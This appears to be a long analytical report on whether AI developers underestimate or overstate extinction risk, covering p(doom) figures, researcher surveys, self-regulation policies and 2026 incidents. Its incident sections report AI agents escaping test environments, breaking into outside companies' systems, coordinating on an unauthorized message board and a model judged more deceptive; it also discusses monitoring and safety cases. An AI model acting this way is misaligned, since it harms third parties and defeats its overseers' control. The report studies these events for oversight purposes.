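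The atmospheric question also needed only one answer for a given type of bomb, while AI developers face a new question with each model. Häggström warns against setting an acceptable risk for each release separately. If every release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would have a 49% chance of surviving 35 releases (0.98³⁵).

The ignition calculation shows that people who share a danger can take it seriously, but not that they did so out of fear for their own lives, because the physicists presumably cared about the rest of the world too.

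### Estimates from people who stayed on the ground

The space shuttle is a contrasting case, because most of the people who judged its safety did not fly in it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the shuttle *Challenger*, found that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the lowest.

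By the end of the program in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

| Assumed risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of at least two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.00135 | about 1 in a million |

This record fits the engineers' figure well and is hard to reconcile with the managers' figure. But a later NASA analysis put the risk on the earliest flights at about 1 in 10, so the engineers may have been too optimistic about those.

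Neither the managers nor the engineers flew, so a difference in personal danger can't explain the gap between their risk estimates. The engineers knew the hardware better. Feynman suggested that the managers either wanted to reassure the government, which paid for the program, or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so little with their engineers. Having to fly might have given the managers a reason to listen, but Rush dived in his own submersible and still dismissed his engineers' warnings.

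### From stories to surveys

All of these cases except the atmospheric calculation and the shuttle's full flight record drew attention because something went wrong, as did the 2008 banking crisis. Many other inventors may have noticed a fault in time, or taken the same risks as Rush and Valier and been lucky. We don't know how many, so we can't say how often people misjudge dangers to themselves.

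Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The bang in 2022 looks obviously important after the implosion, but deep-sea craft do make noises under pressure, as Rush said at the time, and operators presumably hear many that turn out to be harmless. His failure to investigate the bang is stronger evidence against him than his initial guess about its cause.

Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers choose people before knowing what will happen to them. Much of the research concerns drivers, who also risk their own lives. In a 1981 study, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked 161 students in the United States and Sweden to compare their driving with that of others in their group. Among the Americans, 88% put themselves in the safer half and 93% in the more skillful half. Among the Swedes, the figures were 77% and 69%. Benoît and Dubra showed that such results can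 arise without bias, since most drivers have had no serious accident and can reasonably take that as a sign that they drive well.

That defense works less well for drivers who have just had an accident. In 1965 Caroline Preston and Stanley Harris compared 50 drivers hospitalized after accidents with 50 similar drivers who had no accidents on record. The two groups rated their own driving skill about equally, although according to police records, 34 of the 50 injured drivers were responsible for their accidents. The injured drivers may have wanted to avoid blame, but a serious injury had apparently not made them think less of their driving.

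To test whether people simply believe that bad things happen to others, Frank McKenna asked them in 1993 to compare their chance of an accident with the average person's. They thought themselves safer than average as drivers but not as passengers. This suggests that people underestimate a danger partly because they feel in control of it. If the same is true of AI, developers should be more optimistic about their own models than about equally capable models from competitors.

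These studies measure how people compare themselves with others, so they provide little evidence about whether drivers underestimate their actual chance of dying. Driving is also an easy, familiar task for most people, unlike controlling an AI much more capable than its developers.

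## What AI developers say about the risk, and what it shows

Stockton Rush defended the safety of his submersible until he died in it. Many AI developers, by contrast, say that their technology could kill everyone, and some put the chance above 10%. They may still underweight the danger, because a high estimate can be too low, and people can state a number without letting it affect what they do.

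On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but he hears the same people express fear.

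*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

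If Marks is right, AI companies show the reverse of the pattern at NASA, where managers gave much lower estimates of the risk than engineers did. His remark fits Bénabou's prediction that people with more influence have more reason to face bad news. But Anthropic's senior staff may also have joined early because they already feared AI.

Coxon's claim that insiders believe AI could kill everyone is weaker than it sounds, since someone who puts the risk at 1% also believes this. We need insiders' probability estimates to know how large they think the risk is.

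### Ten percent of what?

AI researchers call a person's estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster their "p(doom)." The table gives some well-known examples from Zeteo's article, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

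| Who | When | Event | Time span | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | 2011 | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None given | 10–25% |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
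| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | 2025 | Human extinction | None given | Up to 20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Human extinction | None given | At least 10% |

These estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Amodei's wording includes disasters that many people would survive, possibly including him, so not all of his 25% is risk to his own life. Hubinger's 10% covers only a decade. If the risk stayed the same in every decade, the total would be about 54% by 2100 (1 − 0.9^7.4). But if he expects most of the danger to come with the first superintelligence, and expects that to arrive soon, his total could be little more than 10%.

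Other statements are conditional. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon resigned, wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. Someone could believe that and still think the overall risk is low if they expected better alignment methods to arrive in time. Christiano apparently does not count on that. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

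Bostrom puts the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08% a year, or less than 1% over ten years. If Hubinger is right about a 10% risk of death from AI within a decade, AI is more than ten times as likely to kill a developer in that group over the decade as everything else combined.

### What researchers say when someone asks them

People who post about extinction are not a random sample of AI developers. Hubinger, Marks and Nanda all work on safety, so they may have chosen their jobs because they were worried. Surveys reach people who would never post about the subject, but few surveys look specifically at frontier developers.

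In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. A random subset of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The question set no deadline, and it combined extinction with a loss of power that people might survive. The survey predates most of the recent progress in AI.

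O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities because they think the answers hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. In mid-2024 they instead asked 4,260 AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%.

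This result is consistent with the 2023 survey, since a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance might still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But it suggests that most AI researchers are not constantly afraid of extinction. Researchers who worked for companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. That could reflect inside knowledge, or a wish to think well of their own work.

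Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also compared groups. He emailed 1,090 people and received answers from 111 of them, who rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of the statements bear on how seriously people take the danger:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
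| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, but there were fewer than 20 of them, so their small difference from the academics could easily be due to chance. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much larger. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship for people who work on AI risk, so we would expect them to be concerned.

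Field found that the least worried respondents knew the least about the arguments for worrying. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Not knowing the arguments may keep people calm, but people who find the subject implausible also have little reason to read about it.

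"Industry" in these surveys includes anyone who does AI work for a company, and most of them don't work on frontier models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, studied a more relevant group. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers, including seven current and four former employees of frontier companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The frontier researchers took the possibility of explosive progress more seriously than the academics, who tended to be skeptical.

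Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, but the interviews suggest that frontier developers differ from the rest of the industry in believing that their project may succeed, and therefore that it could be dangerous. The interviewers did not ask for a probability of extinction, and no published survey of a representative sample of frontier staff seems to have included that question.

### High numbers that may still be too low

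Yudkowsky and Soares think the heads of AI companies are, if anything, "lowballing the danger." They compare figures like 20% to what people say when they can't deny a risk but don't want to worry anyone. Coxon's remark about cautious wording in the press supports this view. But if executives privately believe the risk is higher than they admit, they are misleading the public rather than themselves.

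Whether the private estimates are also too low depends largely on how hard alignment is, which the two sides dispute. Readers can still check whether an estimate fits the developer's other beliefs. Suppose a developer sees a 70% chance of superintelligence within a decade, and a 50% chance that it would kill everyone if nobody could control it. For a total risk of 10%, the developer must put the chance of failing to control it at only 29% (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.29 ≈ 0.10). That would be optimistic for a problem that Hubinger says his company has no plan to solve. The 70% and 50% are only illustrations, though, and Hubinger's own estimate is "more than" 10%.

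Developers seem less prone to overprecision when they discuss extinction. Legg gave a range of 5% to 50%, and a former head of alignment at OpenAI gave 10% to 90%. People who give such wide ranges recognize that they are uncertain. They could still be too sure of other things, such as what a safety test has shown.

Developers may also believe their numbers only in the abstract. After giving a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe in an interview, Amodei added that this left a 75% to 90% chance that everything would go fine. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as scope neglect, a failure to respond to the size of a harm. They note that bridge engineers generally aim to keep the chance of serious structural failure over fifty years below 1 in 100,000, and a 10% risk is 10,000 times that limit.

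The bridge comparison shows how much risk AI developers have come to regard as normal. It is weaker evidence that they don't feel the danger, because they expect far larger benefits from AI than a new bridge offers, and someone who wanted those benefits enough might knowingly accept the risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares find better evidence in a remark, made before OpenAI's founding, that AI would probably destroy the world but there would be "great companies" first. They doubt that anyone who really imagined this could say it so lightly. But the remark may have been a joke, and people joke about things that frighten them.

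Some current employees are afraid. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues were scared, and that he would give up all his shares in the company for a 1% higher chance of surviving. At the official value of life, that increase is worth $100,000. If his shares are worth more, he either values his own survival above the official figure or also cares about other people's survival. However, nobody can sell him a higher chance of survival, so he will never have to make the trade.

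We also can't infer from Thomas's fear how his employer makes decisions. According to The Jerusalem Post, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in their video testimonies that AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution.

### Taking the risk for a longer life

Someone who judges the risk accurately, and feels it, may still want to go ahead. Launching is worthwhile at any risk below about 97% in Bostrom's simplest model, which assumes people would live 1,400 years after a successful launch but leaves out the option of waiting. His fuller models let people wait while safety research reduces the risk.

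In one of these models, people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year before superintelligence arrives and a 0.07% chance afterwards. Meanwhile the risk that a launch would kill everyone falls by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting longer is worthwhile as long as the risk is falling faster than people lose their chance to benefit by dying of something else. The wait that gives the longest expected life is

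*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after, and *r* is the rate at which the launch risk falls. If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives these results:

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
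|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 1.6 years |
| 20% | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |

Those who wait still launch at a risk of about 19% if safety improves slowly, and about 3% if it improves quickly. A developer who puts the risk between 10% and 25% and accepts the 1,400-year figure could therefore build superintelligence soon without misjudging their own interests.

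The best delay is often longer for people who care less about the distant future, or who value their thousandth year of life less than their fiftieth. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, it is best to build superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

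In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says he thinks Bostrom misjudges what people want. He says most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to a thousand. He also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and doesn't mention consent, which Häggström would seek from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom restricts his own paper to people now alive and says it does not by itself support any policy.

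Häggström is 58, so on Bostrom's reasoning he should be in more of a hurry than most developers, but he is appalled by the idea of rushing. Age alone therefore doesn't determine whether a person will take the gamble. His objections are mainly about whether anyone should take it on behalf of humanity, so they don't rule out that some developers want to take it for their own sake.

Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should. An individual will die within decades anyway, while humanity could wait a century for safer technology and still use it.

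There is little direct evidence that developers reason this way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized Bostrom's paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). People at frontier companies therefore know the argument, but the summary doesn't show that they act on it. Musk's stated wish to be alive to see what happens sounds more like curiosity than a plan to live for centuries.

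A few prominent figures don't seem to regard human extinction as much of a loss. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed everyone. People who think this way may recognize the danger without being deterred by it.

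### Blaming the race

Developers' most common explanation is that others would build the technology anyway. Marks named commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they can't safely slow the race on their own.

A developer who sincerely believes this should want someone to stop the whole race, and by September 2026 many were asking for that. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a July letter calling for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman quickly agreed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing "at all costs" absurd and favored binding rules for all companies.

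Nine days before Pachocki published his post, OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. He could still be sincere, because a developer who thinks stopping alone is futile will carry on until everyone stops. But a company that wanted to look responsible and expected no rules to pass would behave the same way.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they depend on each other. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down," he said. By slowing down, a company could gain more time to make its own model safe, even if its rivals carried on. In Tan's model of a race, a company gains nothing by holding back because its rival's launch is just as dangerous. A company that thinks it is the most careful has even less reason to hold back.

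Overplacement could matter most here. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff think no rival will act as responsibly as they will. They could be right, but staff at other companies may be just as sure of their own employer.

Researchers do not appear to have published a survey asking staff at frontier AI companies whether their own company is safer than its rivals. They could ask employees of each company to estimate the chance that an equally capable model would cause a disaster if their own employer built it, and if each competitor did. They would then know whether only Anthropic's staff trust their own company most, or whether staff at nearly every company do.

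### The case that developers overstate the risk

Most of the outside forecasts are lower than the developers' figures. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median AI expert gave these probabilities:

| Catastrophe happens by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
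|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median expert saw only a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050. Hubinger sees at least twice that risk in less than half the time, and his estimate is for AI killing everyone, which is much harder than killing a tenth of humanity.

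Other forecasters are far more skeptical. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all specialists in the field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics put it at 0.12%. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. If the skeptics are right, a developer who says 20% is overstating the danger more than a hundredfold.

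Selection may explain part of the gap, because people who fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers. In a larger tournament in 2022, the specialists' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2%. But 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and members of that movement have long worried about AI. Selection could also apply to frontier developers who entered the field to make AI safe.

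Other critics think the numbers are worthless. Even Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, has said that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess," according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yann LeCun agrees that these numbers are guesses but thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Answers can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the organizers of the 2022 tournament surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another.

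In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman says it is irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill everyone. He accepts that AI has solved famous problems but doubts that it can keep improving itself without people. He compares the task to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of the parts but have not got them to sustain one another.

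This doubt is reasonable for one route to catastrophe. It applies less to others, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus, which would not require AI to improve itself. And someone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 10% still expects humanity to survive.

Developers could also gain from exaggerating the risk. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and observers suspected Anthropic of "fear marketing" as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suspect that around 2015, some executives talked about the end of the world partly because it brought them attention and funding. Today such talk hurts developers by alarming lawmakers and encouraging employees to quit.

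Anthropic planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." But companies have a legal reason to disclose every serious risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely its executives think a catastrophe is.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, but forecasters' other predictions about AI can be compared with what has happened so far. The skeptics did badly on technical progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

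AI researchers as a group also underestimated how quickly AI would advance. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, they gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task by about 2060. In another survey a year later, they moved that date to 2047.

Experts have also sometimes overestimated how much AI would change the world. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ many radiologists. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists do more than read scans, and hospitals changed slowly.

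Estimating extinction risk requires forecasting both what AI will be able to do and what would happen then, including how people would respond. Skeptics have a poor record on the first kind of forecast, and some of AI's best-known pioneers have a mixed record on the second.

Underestimating progress could still lower risk estimates substantially. If forecasters gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance, the 2026 experts' figures would imply a 3.6% risk of catastrophe by 2100 (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). With the odds reversed, the risk would be 8.4%. Correcting the underestimate would bring outside experts closer to the developers, but it would barely change the estimate of someone who thinks that even very capable AI is almost certainly safe.

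### What interviews can't settle

Suppose two executives both say the risk is 20% and keep building. One privately believes it is 40% but gives the press a lower number. The other believes it is 5% but gives a higher number to impress colleagues who worry about AI. Someone reading their interviews could not tell which executive held which belief.

Anonymous surveys would remove some of the reasons developers have to misstate their views. They would be most useful if they reached the people who decide on releases and if the questions specified a disaster and a date. Researchers could also ask how much the risk would fall if only the respondent's company stopped, and how much it would fall if every company did. If respondents expected a small drop in the first case and a large one in the second, that would support the claim that developers continue only because they feel unable to stop the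 race alone.

Even if developers answer honestly, their answers don't show whether they underestimate or overestimate the risk. A developer who says 20% is dangerously optimistic if the true risk is 50%, but far too pessimistic if it is 0.12%.

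## Self-regulation when the developer judges its own risk

Researchers can assess how well developers judge danger by comparing their safety decisions with what happened next, since interviews reveal little about it. Frontier companies make most of these decisions under rules they wrote themselves, much as Stockton Rush did with a submersible that no outside body had certified. Anthropic published the first such rules in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the policy research institute GovAI.

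### From a threshold to a release

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explains how these policies generally work. A company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous and tests its models for them. It then decides whether its safeguards are good enough to continue, and is supposed to stop if they aren't.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a current example. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, has four danger thresholds:

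1. A model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
2. A model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of that kind.
3. AI systems have so much access and independence that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
4. AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

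Optimism can affect whether a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold. The fourth threshold requires Anthropic to judge how much of any speed-up came from AI and how much from extra staff or computing power. Someone who hopes to continue will find it easy to attribute the speed-up to computing power. In February 2026 the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but Anthropic (2026) conceded that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like." The company still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which limits the harm if the decision was wrong.

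Optimism can also affect how developers interpret safety tests. Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which results would show that a model is dangerous. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, because nobody yet knows which tests will be needed. But a company that sees the results before deciding what they mean can choose the most reassuring interpretation.

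A test can also miss an ability that a model has. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and its next policy extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic's judgment that these lapses posed minimal risk is plausible for the models of the time, but it was the company's assessment of its own conduct.

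The last step is deciding whether to proceed. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that explain whether it thinks a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. A developer making this comparison could estimate the risk correctly and still go ahead because it overestimates the benefits.

Self-regulation also depends on what a developer believes about its competitors. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping its own models' risks acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated the company's own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry should take, which it says it can't promise to take alone. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument depends on Anthropic being safer than the companies that would overtake it. If Anthropic overestimates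 how safe it is relative to them, an error called overplacement, the case for carrying on is much weaker.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the new policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defense by the person who led the rewrite, concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that this was the company's fault. It also argues that some of the old requirements were distorting safety work. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow.

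Setting a stopping point in advance protects people against wishful thinking later. Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, did not name a stopping point when another submersible owner asked him for one.

### Modest errors multiply

Suppose a company is somewhat too optimistic at three points in this process. The table compares its beliefs with the truth in an invented case.

| | Company's belief | Truth |
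|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new model has a dangerous ability | 15% | 30% |
| Chance that tests reveal the ability if it is there | 95% | 70% |
| Chance that safeguards hold if a dangerous model passes the tests | 95% | 80% |
| Chance that releasing a model that passed leads to disaster | 0.04% | 2.3% |

A harmless model always passes in this example. The company therefore thinks the chance that a model is dangerous after passing is

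(0.15 × 0.05) ÷ (0.15 × 0.05 + 0.85) = 0.9%

and it expects the safeguards to fail in 5% of those cases, for a total risk of about 1 in 2,300. The same calculation with the true figures gives 1 in 44, which is about 50 times higher. Each belief would sound reasonable in a meeting, so a reviewer who checked only one of them might find little to object to.

A general wish for good news would make the company too optimistic at all three steps. If it were too pessimistic at one of them, the errors would partly cancel.

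### Test systems that were not isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the models' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model that work on their own) had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, though OpenAI meant to keep their environments separate.

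OpenAI misjudged where the danger lay. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's pre-deployment tests also missed new kinds of failure, which staff saw when they tried out a model built for long tasks.

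Anthropic made a similar mistake. On July 30 it disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models entered real organizations' systems. It had told the models they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment. In September it added a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this serious.

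Anthropic's explanation changed between the two reports. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it judged that the models' reasoning was biased toward that conclusion, despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said.

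In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the setup rather than its product, which was the more comfortable explanation. A tendency to see the best in its own models could account for this, but so could a hurry to tell the public. Anthropic gives the second reason, and it corrected itself within two months.

Between those reports, on August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The claim could be true, because each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent that stuck to its assigned task, whereas many of OpenAI's agents had worked together. But Anthropic made the claim before it had found the fourth incident or finished studying the first three.

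### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI also paused some of its work, despite the expense and delay. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Other research and product work continued.

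OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to a news report in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

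In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

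OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on September 1 that the company had, for the first time, put a model in the highest cybersecurity danger category of its framework, so it had to meet stricter conditions before releasing the model. A developer determined to see no danger would have argued for a lower category.

A company that ignored risk would be unlikely to make these decisions, but the people who made them may not have been motivated by fear for their own lives. The company's models had just broken into another firm, so it had its reputation to protect and faced possible lawsuits and new regulation.

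### What a year of incidents can't reveal

Bias is the difference between what a developer expected and what it should have expected, so the events of 2026 alone do not show whether Anthropic was biased. Three incidents occurred in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. If Anthropic had correctly forecast that rate, the same three organizations would still have had intruders. Anthropic evidently believed that the test environment was offline, but it published no estimate of how likely that belief was to be wrong.

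Mistakes of too little caution are also much more likely to show up in the record than mistakes of too much. Suppose two companies each build 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. The first company releases 95 models, including 5 dangerous ones, and has 5 disasters. The second releases only 50, all harmless, and has no disasters. But it has held back 40 harmless models along with the 10 dangerous ones, and nobody can tell which are which, so its 40 mistakes go unrecorded. Likewise, if GPT-6.1 Astra would have been safe to release, we will probably never find out.

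Because the harm in these incidents also fell on other organizations, the incidents are better evidence of how developers handle risks to others than of how they judge risks to themselves. But the same people use similar tests and safeguards against catastrophic risks, so believing without good reason that a system is sealed could kill them as well as others.

### Putting the argument in writing

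One way to catch optimistic errors is to make developers write down why they think a model is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new models are harder to predict than a plane or a nuclear plant.

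In the invented example above, a safety case would have to state that the tests catch 95% of dangerous abilities and give the evidence for that figure. A skeptical reader could then question whether the evidence supports it.

A safety case can fail badly when its writers assume from the start that the system is safe. In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry into the accident, found that the fleet's recently completed safety case had missed the design flaws that could cause such a fire. Its writers had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

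Writing an argument can even make people more optimistic if they never test it, as the experiment with founders in Utah suggested.

AI adds another problem, which Anthropic raises in its policy. Models may soon do much of the research behind a safety case. A model that is good at deception could manipulate the evidence about itself, so the safety case might be most convincing for the most dangerous models.

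### Outside reviewers

An outside auditor has less reason than the developer to hope that a model is safe, unless the auditor's pay depends on a favorable finding. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

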